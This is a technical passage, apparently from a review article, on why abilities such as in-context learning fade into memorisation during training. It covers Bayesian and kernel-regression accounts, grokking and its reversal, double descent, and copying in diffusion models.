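Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC jumped at around the step where performance on new tasks peaked, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent. The LLC of all the networks fell late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

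### Predicting behaviour with three fitted numbers

The free-energy account predicts the direction of change but not its timing, because nobody knows how many training steps correspond to one unit of n. Wurgaft and colleagues built a model that does predict numbers. They borrowed an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains a learner's behaviour as the best possible adaptation to its data under certain constraints. Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average:

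prediction = p × memorising predictor + (1 − p) × generalising predictor.

Both predictors are themselves Bayesian, so Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical. The weight p is the probability that a constrained Bayesian learner would give to the memorising predictor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is the complexity penalty. When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight.

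To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, together with any data it needs, such as a table of stored tasks. They compressed the result with four standard compression programs and took the smallest size, K. This is a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, which cannot be computed in general. The penalty is

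ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the memorising and generalising predictors.

The model has three fitted quantities:

- **γ** sets how strongly the difference in loss counts.
- **α** sets how inefficiently training uses data. At α = 0, the evidence for memorising grows in proportion to the number of steps. At α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.
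- **β** sets how strongly complexity counts. A lower value softens the penalty.

The same three numbers have to fit all the checkpoints of 11 training runs, each with a different number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested them on the rest. The mixture that Park and colleagues used for Markov chains has separate weights for every combination, so it would often need more than 900 fitted numbers for the same data.

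Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this for 72 sets of runs, varying the task, input length, number of dimensions and network width. They also compared p with a measure they had not used for fitting, each network's position between the two predictors on a scale from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising).

| Task | Average match with the network's predictions | Correlation of p with the network's position |
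|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The model also predicts when a general rule will give way to memorising. Setting η to zero gives

N\* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of the complexity penalty to the loss gap makes the general rule last four times as long. More tasks raise the penalty and shrink the loss gap, which would explain why adding urns made the general rule last disproportionately longer. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, the network with 256 urns for 2 million, and the one with 512 for 10 million. The last two switched to memorising even more slowly than predicted.

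Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret this as a weaker preference for simplicity in larger networks. Because they fitted β separately for each width, their model describes this effect but does not predict it.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Both accounts borrow from a theory of Bayesian learners, but networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through weight space. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the free-energy theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to ordinary training remains a conjecture. Carroll and colleagues accept this but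 argue that a similar, still unknown principle governs gradient descent, because the shape of the loss around a solution should influence any path that passes near it.

One mathematical result makes this more plausible. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, studied an idealised form of gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. They calculated how long the weights stay near one solution before the noise carries them over a barrier to another. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the average time is proportional to

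ε^(λ − d/2) × e^(h/ε),

where ε is the noise level, h is the height of the barrier and d is the number of weights. At a noise level of 0.01, lowering the LLC by 1 makes the stay about 100 times as long, so the weights linger near simple solutions. However, the formula applies to two solutions with equal loss, whereas memorising has the lower loss in the experiments on fading. In real training, the noise also varies with the weights.

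The free-energy formula is an approximation that leaves out smaller terms, the largest of which grow with log log n. At n = 54,500, log n is 10.9 and log log n is 2.4, so these terms are not negligible if their coefficients differ much between the two solutions. Carroll and colleagues assume that they cancel, and acknowledge that any difference would matter most when n is small. The theory is supposed to explain why the simple solution appears first at this small-n stage.

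The formula also implies a much more abrupt change than experiments usually show. In the example above, the odds are about 126 to 1 in favour of the general rule at n = 54,000 and 70 to 1 against it at n = 55,000. But the transformers trained on Markov chains shifted to memorising gradually. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, α spreads the change out by slowing the accumulation of evidence.

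### Does every general rule fade in the end?

According to the free-energy formula, a solution with even slightly lower loss must eventually be favored. Some networks nevertheless stayed with ridge, possibly because of limited capacity, short training or a loss of flexibility. Carroll and colleagues add that real training may depart from the Bayesian pattern, but they reach no firm conclusion. Short training alone seems a doubtful explanation, because even with 256 tasks, performance on new tasks peaked at step 29,700 of 150,000.

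Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the slow drift they saw in the urn task also occurs in regression. With 256 or 512 tasks, their networks kept getting closer to ridge during training, but they approached dMMSE even faster. This suggests where training may be heading, but it isn't evidence of a lost ability, because the networks were still getting better at generalising.

Some of their other networks stopped partway to the memorising predictor, although the model predicted that they would reach it. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, brought the networks closer to the predicted course. In one regression experiment, however, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training, but not when it took 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their current assumptions do not cover this.

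### Is the complexity term too flexible?

A good fit is less impressive if the researchers can adjust the measure of complexity to suit the result. The compressed size of a Python program does not reflect which operations are easy for a transformer. In classification with 16-dimensional items, the memorising and generalising programs had about the same compressed size when there were few items, but the transformers clearly favoured memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those three sets of runs, which they acknowledge as a limitation of their measure.

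They answer the charge of overfitting by pointing out that the model also works on the combinations they left out of the fit, and that it does much worse when any one of the three fitted numbers is removed. Without β, it penalises complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicts memorising far too early. But the left-out combinations came from the same grid as the rest, so most of them had close neighbours in the fit. The model also applies only after a short initial period, once the network's behaviour resembles a mixture of the two predictors. The results are therefore strong evidence that networks move between these predictors in a regular way, but weaker evidence that complexity as measured by compression is the reason.

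### Predictions without fitted numbers

Two theories from 2026 don't use curve fitting. Turnbull and Simon's theory, covered in the next section, doesn't use competing circuits either. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied the same urn task as Wurgaft and colleagues and calculated how much data each strategy needs.

Suppose there are D urns and K types of ball, and the training data consist of N sequences of T draws. To memorise the urns, a learner has to estimate D(K − 1) independent probabilities. Even the best possible learner then has an average excess loss of about

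D(K − 1) / (2NT),

so memorising needs at least roughly DK draws in total. The general rule, which counts the balls seen so far and adds one to each count, belongs to a family with only K² parameters. The amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on the number of urns. If there are enough urns, the general rule therefore becomes available first. With 32 types of ball, 512 urns and 128 draws per sequence, the scale for memorising is about 128 sequences. With 1,024 urns it is 256.

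This theory also has a complexity penalty, but Cagnetta and Christensen derive it from the data. The information the training sequences provide about the urns grows as D(K − 1)/2 × log N. This has the same form as the complexity term in the free-energy formula, except that half the number of unknown probabilities replaces the LLC.

One-layer transformers matched the calculation closely. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the losses against NT/(DK), the curves for different numbers of urns and balls coincided, both for the falling loss on familiar urns and for the rising loss on new ones. They conclude that fading is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the model's parameters or its training.

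Their experiments compared networks trained on different amounts of data, each at its best checkpoint on held-out sequences from familiar urns. They did not follow one network through training, so the results show which solution the data support rather than how quickly gradient descent reaches it. This may explain why the amount of data needed for memorising grows in proportion to the number of urns, while the training time in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments grew faster. The extra delay could come from inefficient use of the data, which α is meant to capture.

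*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) does track the loss over time, under the kind of noisy gradient descent that Wang and Zhu analysed. The training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of tasks. The test loss rose when there were few tasks but fell steadily when there were many, so this model too showed no sign of fading at high task diversity.

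## Can a capability fade without competing circuits?

In the explanations so far, the network moves between at least two separate solutions. But the ability to solve new regression tasks also rises and falls in Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression, which has fixed features, so no circuits can form or compete. They argue that the general rule is an unfinished version of the memorizing solution. The learner first picks up the simplest parts of that solution, which work on any task, and then adds details that help only on the training tasks.

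### Kernel regression and spectral bias

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with all n training inputs:

prediction = a₁ × K(new input, input 1) + … + aₙ × K(new input, input n).

The kernel K is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are. Training sets only the numbers a₁ to aₙ. An ordinary neural network can also change which inputs it treats as similar, a process called feature learning.

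Kernel regression still describes some neural networks well. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) explain in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* that an extremely wide network with suitable random starting weights learns the same function as kernel regression with a particular kernel. In their tests, a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units matched the theory until the training set became large.

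Every kernel makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The target function is a sum of basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that depends on the kernel and the inputs. Patterns with larger eigenvalues need fewer training examples, an effect called spectral bias. For many common kernels, the easiest patterns are low-degree polynomials. With D input coordinates, learning the patterns of degree k takes on the order of D^k/k! examples. If D is 100, that is about 100 examples for degree one, 5,000 for degree two and 167,000 for degree three.

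### The general rule as unfinished memorising

With enough training sequences, kernel regression on the regression task arrives at the memorizing solution, dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon calculated which polynomial components make up this function. Even degrees contribute nothing, and kernel regression learns the others in ascending order:

| Degree | Statistic of the training tasks | Effect on the prediction |
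|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | Uses the average training task |
| 3 | Covariance | Approximates the general rule |
| 5 | Skewness | Starts to favour the training tasks |
| 7 | Kurtosis | Favours them more strongly |

The main degree-three term multiplies the query (the x whose y is still unknown) by the sum of yx over the example pairs. Inputs with large outputs count for more in this sum, so it points roughly along the hidden vector, whether or not that vector is on the list. Ridge regression, the general rule, also corrects for unevenly spread inputs, but this correction matters less as the sequence gets longer.

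Higher-degree terms multiply several such estimates, which shifts the prediction towards the listed tasks. The earlier case with two training tasks, w = −1 and w = 1, illustrates this. After one example with x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the dMMSE estimate of w is tanh(4y). The table gives the best approximation to this curve that a learner limited to certain powers of y can achieve on the training data.

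| Highest power of y | Estimate of w | Mean squared error on the training tasks | Estimate at y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8y | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.23y − 0.20y³ | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.55y − 0.51y³ + 0.06y⁵ | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| No limit | tanh(4y) | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The straight line in the first row is exactly the ridge estimate, even though the learner has seen only two tasks. Each additional power lowers the error on those two tasks but also moves the estimate for a new task at w = 0.5 towards 1, the nearest task on the list.

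The line matches ridge because the best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the tasks. The pool of −1 and 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the normal distribution that ridge assumes. The two distributions differ only in higher-order statistics. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and for tasks with mean 0 and variance 1 it is the average of w³. Kurtosis, measured relative to a normal distribution, is the average of w⁴ minus 3 for such tasks. It is 0 for the normal distribution and −2 for this pool.

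These statistics are called cumulants, and each order captures only what the lower orders leave out. The first two are the mean and the variance (or covariance, in several dimensions), and all the others are zero for a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the pool with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance turns the dMMSE formula into ridge regression. They use this to explain the effect of task diversity. In a random pool of M tasks, the higher cumulants that arise by chance shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves them and leaves less to memorise.

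On this account, the degree-three component stays at full strength and nothing replaces the general rule, but the later components spoil the model's predictions on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon therefore call transience an underfitting phenomenon, because the model generalises only before it has finished fitting its training objective.

### Tests with fixed features

The first test compared calculated learning curves with the results of real kernel regression on 16 tasks, with five-number hidden vectors and seven example pairs per sequence. The two agreed closely up to 50,000 training sequences, the largest number tested. The rest of the curves, up to 10¹² sequences and including the return to memorising, were only calculated. Exact kernel regression compares every pair of training sequences, so it soon runs out of memory as their number grows.

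To reach the later phase, Turnbull and Simon used two-layer random-feature networks. The first layer stays fixed at its random starting weights and only the output weights change, so these networks approximate kernel regression while training on billions of sequences. With eight tasks and four-number hidden vectors, the error on new tasks was lowest at around a million sequences, when the network had learned the degree-three component. The error rose again after about ten million, as the degree-five component grew. This is direct evidence that an ability can fade in a network whose internal features never change.

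Another random-feature network learned to generalise from only four tasks. The hidden vectors had three numbers, and the researchers chose tasks with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. After about a million sequences, the network began to learn the general rule, and it eventually solved new tasks almost perfectly. It showed no memorising after nearly a billion sequences, although the theory predicts that it eventually would. This was a single run with unusually long sequences of 96 examples, which make the degree-three approximation very accurate. Four tasks are enough because they cover every direction. A random pool with fewer tasks than dimensions misses some directions, and the degree-three term cannot recover the part of a new task that lies in them.

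Turnbull and Simon also varied the number of tasks from 1 to 1,024 in random-feature networks. With up to four tasks, the error on new tasks followed that of dMMSE. As the number of tasks increased from four to about 64, the error moved towards that of ridge. This resembles the task-diversity effect in transformers. However, they stopped training near the best degree-three solution, and the degree-five terms would have needed at least a hundred times more training to develop. The experiment therefore shows how diversity improves the general rule, but it doesn't show how long the rule lasts.

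### Changing the statistics of a transformer's tasks

Transformers do learn features, so the theory might not apply to them. Turnbull and Simon tested this with 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks with eight-number hidden vectors. All the pools had mean zero and the same variance in every direction, but their higher cumulants differed.

| Task pool | Size of third cumulant | Size of fourth cumulant | Memorising |
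|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Starts first |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.4 | Starts later |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | 0 | At most 0.002 | Does not start within 300,000 steps |

A symmetric pool consists of 128 vectors and their negatives, which cancels skewness and every other odd cumulant. The researchers adjusted the vectors numerically to reduce the kurtosis. All the transformers first approached ridge regression, and those trained on pools with lower kurtosis stayed near it longer. The ideal memorising predictors for the different pools had similar errors on new tasks, so differences between these predictors do not explain the timing.

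The clean comparison is between the two symmetric pools, because the random pool also has skewness and the change in kurtosis alone may not explain why its network memorised first. The experiment does not isolate kurtosis completely, since the adjustment also suppressed the sixth cumulant, but it does show that the number of tasks alone does not determine when memorising starts.

Turnbull and Simon go further and write that how close the tasks are to a normal distribution matters, but the number of tasks does not. The transformer experiment does not establish that the number is irrelevant, because every pool had 256 tasks. The result is also compatible with an explanation based on competing circuits, since a memorising circuit might get too little training signal to start forming without informative low-order statistics.

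### Simple statistics first in other networks

Other networks that learn features also rely on simple statistics early in training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use the mean and covariance of their inputs and only later use higher-order statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, showed that classifiers can learn to work from simple statistics alone and later lose that ability. They trained networks on real photographs and tested them on artificial images that matched only the mean, or the mean and covariance, of each class. Accuracy on these images rose early in training and later fell, often to below chance. In another test, they altered photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance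 of another, for example giving an aeroplane the statistics of a truck. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to the change.

The pattern was more complicated in language models. Belrose and colleagues generated text that matched the training data only in how often single tokens, or pairs of tokens, occur. The loss of Pythia models on this text fell until between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. In the largest model, the second fall coincided with better use of the context, so in-context learning may have made up for the earlier rise. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

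These results show the same order of learning outside regression, but they do not identify the mechanism. A network could become sensitive to complex statistics by refining a single function or by building new circuits.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

In-context learning (ICL) does not depend on attention heads. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) without attention can learn in context about as well as transformers with the same computing budget. The random-feature networks show that competing circuits are not necessary for fading either. But they may still cause it in transformers, and the two accounts lead to different expectations:

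| Observation | Competing circuits | One function gaining detail |
|---|---|---|
| State of the general component after fading | Weakened or gone | Still at full strength |
| Runs that differ only in their random seed | Can end with different strategies | Should follow similar curves |
| Internal features during the change | Reorganise | Need not change |
| Higher cumulants removed, same number of tasks | Later memorising only if this slows the memorising circuit | Later memorising |

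The first three rows are evidence for the circuit explanation in some transformers. When ICL faded in Singh and colleagues' character-labelling network, the first-layer attention it depended on disappeared, although both strategies used the second layer. In the Markov chain experiments, networks near the lower threshold learned different strategies depending on the seed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also reports that, in a network trained on 64 chains, the internal task vectors formed a diffuse cloud early in training and later separated into a cluster for each chain. The hidden layer of a random-feature network cannot reorganise in this way.

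The evidence for the last row comes from regression, so it may differ from the other evidence only because the tasks differ. A direct test would track both the polynomial components and the circuits in the same regression transformer, using pools with different kurtosis. Turnbull and Simon tracked the components in their random-feature networks but reported only errors for the transformers.

The same pools could also test Carroll and colleagues' explanation, which relies on loss and complexity and does not require particular circuits. If this explanation is right, lower kurtosis should either shrink dMMSE's training advantage or raise its measured complexity relative to ridge.

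### Limits of the kernel account

The calculations apply to linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Even there, the method of finding the components relies on approximations that Turnbull and Simon checked numerically but did not prove in general. They expect the general rule to be a simplified form of memorising in other in-context tasks too, but they do not show this for character labels, Markov chains or natural language. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) makes a similar argument about learning degree by degree in image generators.

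The degree-three approximation also falls short of what transformers achieve. With L examples and hidden vectors of d numbers, it recovers on average only a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of a new task's vector. This is 64% in the transformer experiment, where L = 16 and d = 8. A degree-five term can add 21 percentage points, but transformers in earlier experiments matched ridge regression closely. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning learn this term early when the tasks have little skewness.

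The random-feature network was also slower, needing about ten million sequences before it began to memorise eight tasks, while the transformer with the random pool began to memorise 256 larger tasks within a run of 19 million. Fixed features can reproduce the order of events, but feature learning probably has a large effect on their timing.

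## Can a network lose a rule that it learned late in training?

In the experiments so far, networks learned a general rule early and memorised their training tasks later. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. This late rule seems to last if the training set is large enough and training includes weight decay. But networks have lost it after their training set shrank, and one pair of researchers report that it also fades during extremely long training without weight decay.

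### Memorising first, generalising later

The standard example of a rule learned late is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for instance, 90 + 10 is 3, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums in total. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) describes a transformer that trained on 30% of them. It got every training sum right after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on the other sums surged only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. When 45% of the sums were used for training, accuracy on the training sums and the other sums rose together. In large-scale training, too, test curves usually follow training curves closely, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out.

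Earlier researchers worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer learns for this task. To add a and b modulo p, it gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of

cos(ω₁(a + b − c)) + cos(ω₂(a + b − c)) + …,

where each ω is 2πk/p for some whole number k. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or p, so every cosine is 1. One frequency is not enough to single out this answer. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998. With k = 49, the same wrong answer gets −0.91, so a few frequencies together can separate the right answer from all the others.

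Many groups have reproduced grokking, always with a fixed training set. Some researchers attribute it to "slingshots", which are sudden spikes in the loss caused by the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). But Varma, Shah and colleagues saw no such spikes in most of their experiments in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports slingshots in a network that never generalised.

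### Why the rule wins when there is enough data

Varma and colleagues explain grokking in terms of circuit efficiency, which is the size of the logit a circuit produces per unit of weight norm. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay penalises its square.

Once every training answer is right, a network can lower its prediction loss further by making the correct logits larger, but this requires larger weights, which increase the weight penalty. If a memorising circuit and a general rule both give the right answers, the network can get the same logits with smaller weights by relying on the more efficient one. In grokking, the rule is more efficient but slower to learn, so training first builds the memorising circuit and then shifts weight norm to the rule.

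Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. Test loss fell after a delay when the rule was more efficient and slower to learn. It never fell when the rule was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both circuits were learned at the same speed.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set, because a memorising circuit has to store each training sum, while the rule works for any sum. In a made-up example, the rule needs a squared norm of 1,500 to produce a given logit, and the memorising circuit needs 1 per training sum. The memorising circuit is therefore more efficient below 1,500 training sums, and the rule is more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. It does not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because changing that strength scales the penalty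 on both circuits equally.

To test this, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the networks relied almost entirely on the rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, while the norm of the others stayed the same.

Carroll and colleagues describe grokking as the reverse of transience, because in grokking the network moves to a simpler solution with equal loss. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains why L2 regularization can make in-context learning last.

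### Removing data removes the rule

If the training set shrinks below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than using the rule, so the network should lose the rule. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training them on only 390 to 1,494 of the sums. They tried seven subset sizes with ten random seeds each.

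Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the removed sums, which the networks had once trained on, fell to nearly zero with small subsets and to middling values with intermediate ones. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to final accuracy. The same researchers found ungrokking in nine other tasks, most of them modular arithmetic.

Ungrokking is not strictly a transient capability, because the training data changed. It is closer to catastrophic forgetting, although the researchers removed examples without adding new ones.

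The critical size also depends on a network's history. Networks that already had the rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, but a network that started from scratch reached that level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size oversimplified. Their theory also relies on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it, usually more slowly.

The theory implies that the rule should last if the training data stays the same and is above the critical size. One run with 1,532 sums raises a small doubt. Its test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million passes through the data and then rose to 100%, but its test loss later went up again, and the researchers do not know why.

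### A collapse after millions of steps

Without weight decay, the efficiency theory gives no reason for the rule to last. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with three layers to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 images. They used AdamW, a common optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and no weight decay. Training ran for ten million steps, or two million passes through the images.

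Accuracy on new images peaked at about one million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this "anti-grokking". With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy on new images dipped only slightly and then levelled off.

Prakash and Martin's follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), reports two more cases. In a digit-classification network with smaller starting weights, average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%. In a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, it fell from 97% to 68%. Training accuracy was 100% before and after both declines. The networks kept much of their ability, since chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for the sums, although the paper describes the collapse as a return to chance. It does not report the optimiser, weight decay or number of steps for the transformer.

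Parts of the rule also survived inside the transformer. Its logits, averaged over all sums, were still highest for the right answer, and its attention heads still used the same frequencies. The vectors that represent the numbers had changed more. A few frequencies dominated them at the peak, but after the collapse their content was spread over many.

### Signs of the collapse in the weights

Prakash and Martin looked for signs of anti-grokking that a developer could detect without any test data. For each layer's weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the longer side of the matrix. These measure how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in its input. In trained networks, large eigenvalues often follow a power law:

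frequency of an eigenvalue ∝ (eigenvalue)^(−α).

A lower α means very large eigenvalues are more common. In the theory behind the method, 2 is the ideal value and anything lower indicates overfitting.

The other sign is a "correlation trap". To look for one, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of W, which destroys any pattern among them, and recalculated the eigenvalues. A trap is an eigenvalue far above the upper limit that random matrix theory predicts. A single extreme weight w can produce one, because the largest eigenvalue is at least w²/N. In the collapsed digit network, one weight in the first layer had reached about −14.8, while most were near zero.

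| Measure | Before generalising | At peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α, digit network | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Average α, addition transformer | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Traps, digit network | 0 | 0 | 7.5 in layer 1, 1 in layer 2 |
| Traps per layer, addition transformer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The exponent α fell in the digit network but rose in the transformer, almost to its value before the transformer had learned the rule, so it is not a consistent sign of lost ability. Traps appeared in both networks, but they also appeared in the digit network with weight decay, whose accuracy hardly fell. A trap therefore does not imply a large loss of ability.

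It is also unclear whether either sign gives advance warning. The 2025 paper says α falls below 2 just before and during the collapse, but the 2026 paper says this happens just after accuracy drops. The 2025 paper also lists one trap in each layer of the digit network at peak accuracy, while the 2026 paper lists none.

An unstable optimiser might have caused the collapse. AdamW divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so when recent gradients are close to zero, an occasional larger one can change a weight by far too much. Prakash and Martin mention that similar traps appear in a comparable network with a very high learning rate, which fits this explanation. They say that other optimisers still need testing. They tracked accuracy rather than loss, so it is uncertain whether the training loss was still falling, as the definition of a transient capability requires.

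No other group seems to have reproduced the collapse. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses it but includes no experiment longer than 50,000 steps. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* also uses the term "anti-grokking", but for a way of splitting the data that prevents grokking altogether.

### A temporary rule despite weight decay

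There is better evidence of fading on unchanged data in a version of modular arithmetic that requires in-context learning (ICL). He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by modulo 29.

A hidden pair (a, b) defines each task. The network sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z and must predict z for new values of x and y. The researchers trained the network on some of the 841 possible tasks and used others for an out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

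A network can solve new tasks by combining examples. Suppose it sees that (3, 5) gives 26 and (1, 0) gives 2. Since (4, 5) is the sum of these inputs, its answer must be 26 + 2 = 28, whatever the coefficients a and b are. Four-layer networks learned to do this, while two-layer networks mostly managed only the simpler case where the new input is a multiple of one earlier input.

He et al. trained a six-layer network on 256 tasks for 200,000 steps. Its accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell, and the researchers recommend stopping such training early. Accuracy also rose and then fell in some four-layer networks, but not when they used more training tasks or a larger share of the possible inputs.

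The rule faded even though He and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 2.0, twice the standard value in Varma and colleagues' experiments, so weight decay does not always preserve a general rule. The theory of circuit efficiency could still explain this if 256 tasks are few enough to make memorising more efficient. The rule would then appear first because it is faster to learn, and fade because it is less efficient, the reverse of grokking. Nobody has measured the efficiency of the two solutions in this network. He and colleagues attribute the decline to competing circuits, but they infer this from the shape of the loss curves and did not track the circuits during training.

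They report no optimiser instability, and the curve is an average over three seeds, so a single bad step is an unlikely cause. Working independently, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) reproduced the rise in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They used the same task and a six-layer network, and found high accuracy on new tasks with 256 and 512 training tasks, but do not report any later decline. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the full rise and fall at moderate task diversity, but in other in-context tasks.

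### When a decline reverses

A long decline in test performance can also be temporary. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues on the same data. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows this in a five-layer image classifier whose training set had random labels on 20% of the images. The error tends to peak at about the time the network fits all its training examples, according to *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021).

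A common explanation for epoch-wise double descent is that the network learns some features quickly and others slowly. Each group contributes a U-shaped error curve, which falls as the network learns useful patterns and rises as it fits noise. The total error starts to rise once the network overfits the fast features, then falls again as it learns the slow ones. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions for this pattern in a simple model, so the pattern does not require an unstable optimiser.

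Several groups have reproduced the effect, but test error does not always fall a second time. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), wide image classifiers recovered, while narrow ones did not within 4,000 passes through the data. In the first anti-grokking run, test accuracy was still low when training ended, about nine million steps after its peak, so a later recovery remains possible.

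## Why do diffusion models create new images before they copy their training data?

Diffusion models are image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. A model trained for long enough on a small collection first learns to make new images and later begins to reproduce its training images, while its training loss keeps falling. New images come first because the network quickly learns the patterns that the training images share, and only slowly learns the details of each one. Copying starts later when there are more training images, which may be why models trained on huge collections mostly produce new images.

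### Adding noise and learning to remove it

At each training step, the program picks an image, adds random noise to every pixel and has the network predict that noise:

noisy image = clean image + σ × noise.

The number σ sets the noise level and varies from example to example. (Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which makes no difference here.) The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean image:

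estimate = noisy image − σ × predicted noise.

At high noise levels the estimate is a blur, because many different images could lie behind the noise. At low levels it is sharp.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, computes the estimate and moves a small step towards it, which leaves slightly less noise. It repeats this, typically a few hundred times. The estimate minus the noisy image, all divided by σ², is called the score, so learning to remove noise amounts to learning the score at every noise level. The score points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable.

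### Why the lowest loss means copying

The noise is new at every step, but the clean images come from a fixed collection of n images. For such a collection, the estimate with the lowest possible loss is

estimate = p₁ × image 1 + … + pₙ × image n, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²),

where dᵢ is the distance between the noisy image and training image i. The memorizing solution in the regression task (dMMSE) has the same form, with hidden vectors in place of images.

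As the noise level falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image. Suppose an image is a single pixel, the training set contains only the values −1 and 1, and the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the best estimates when the noisy pixel is 0.3.

| Noise level σ | Best estimate for the training set | Best estimate for the true distribution |
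|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A generator that uses the training-set estimates must end with the pixel at −1 or 1. One that uses the estimates for the true distribution barely moves the pixel in the final steps, so the pixel can end at any value. More data hardly helps the exact solution, which avoids copying only if the number of images grows exponentially with the number of independent ways they can vary, as *First Learn, Then Memorize* points out.

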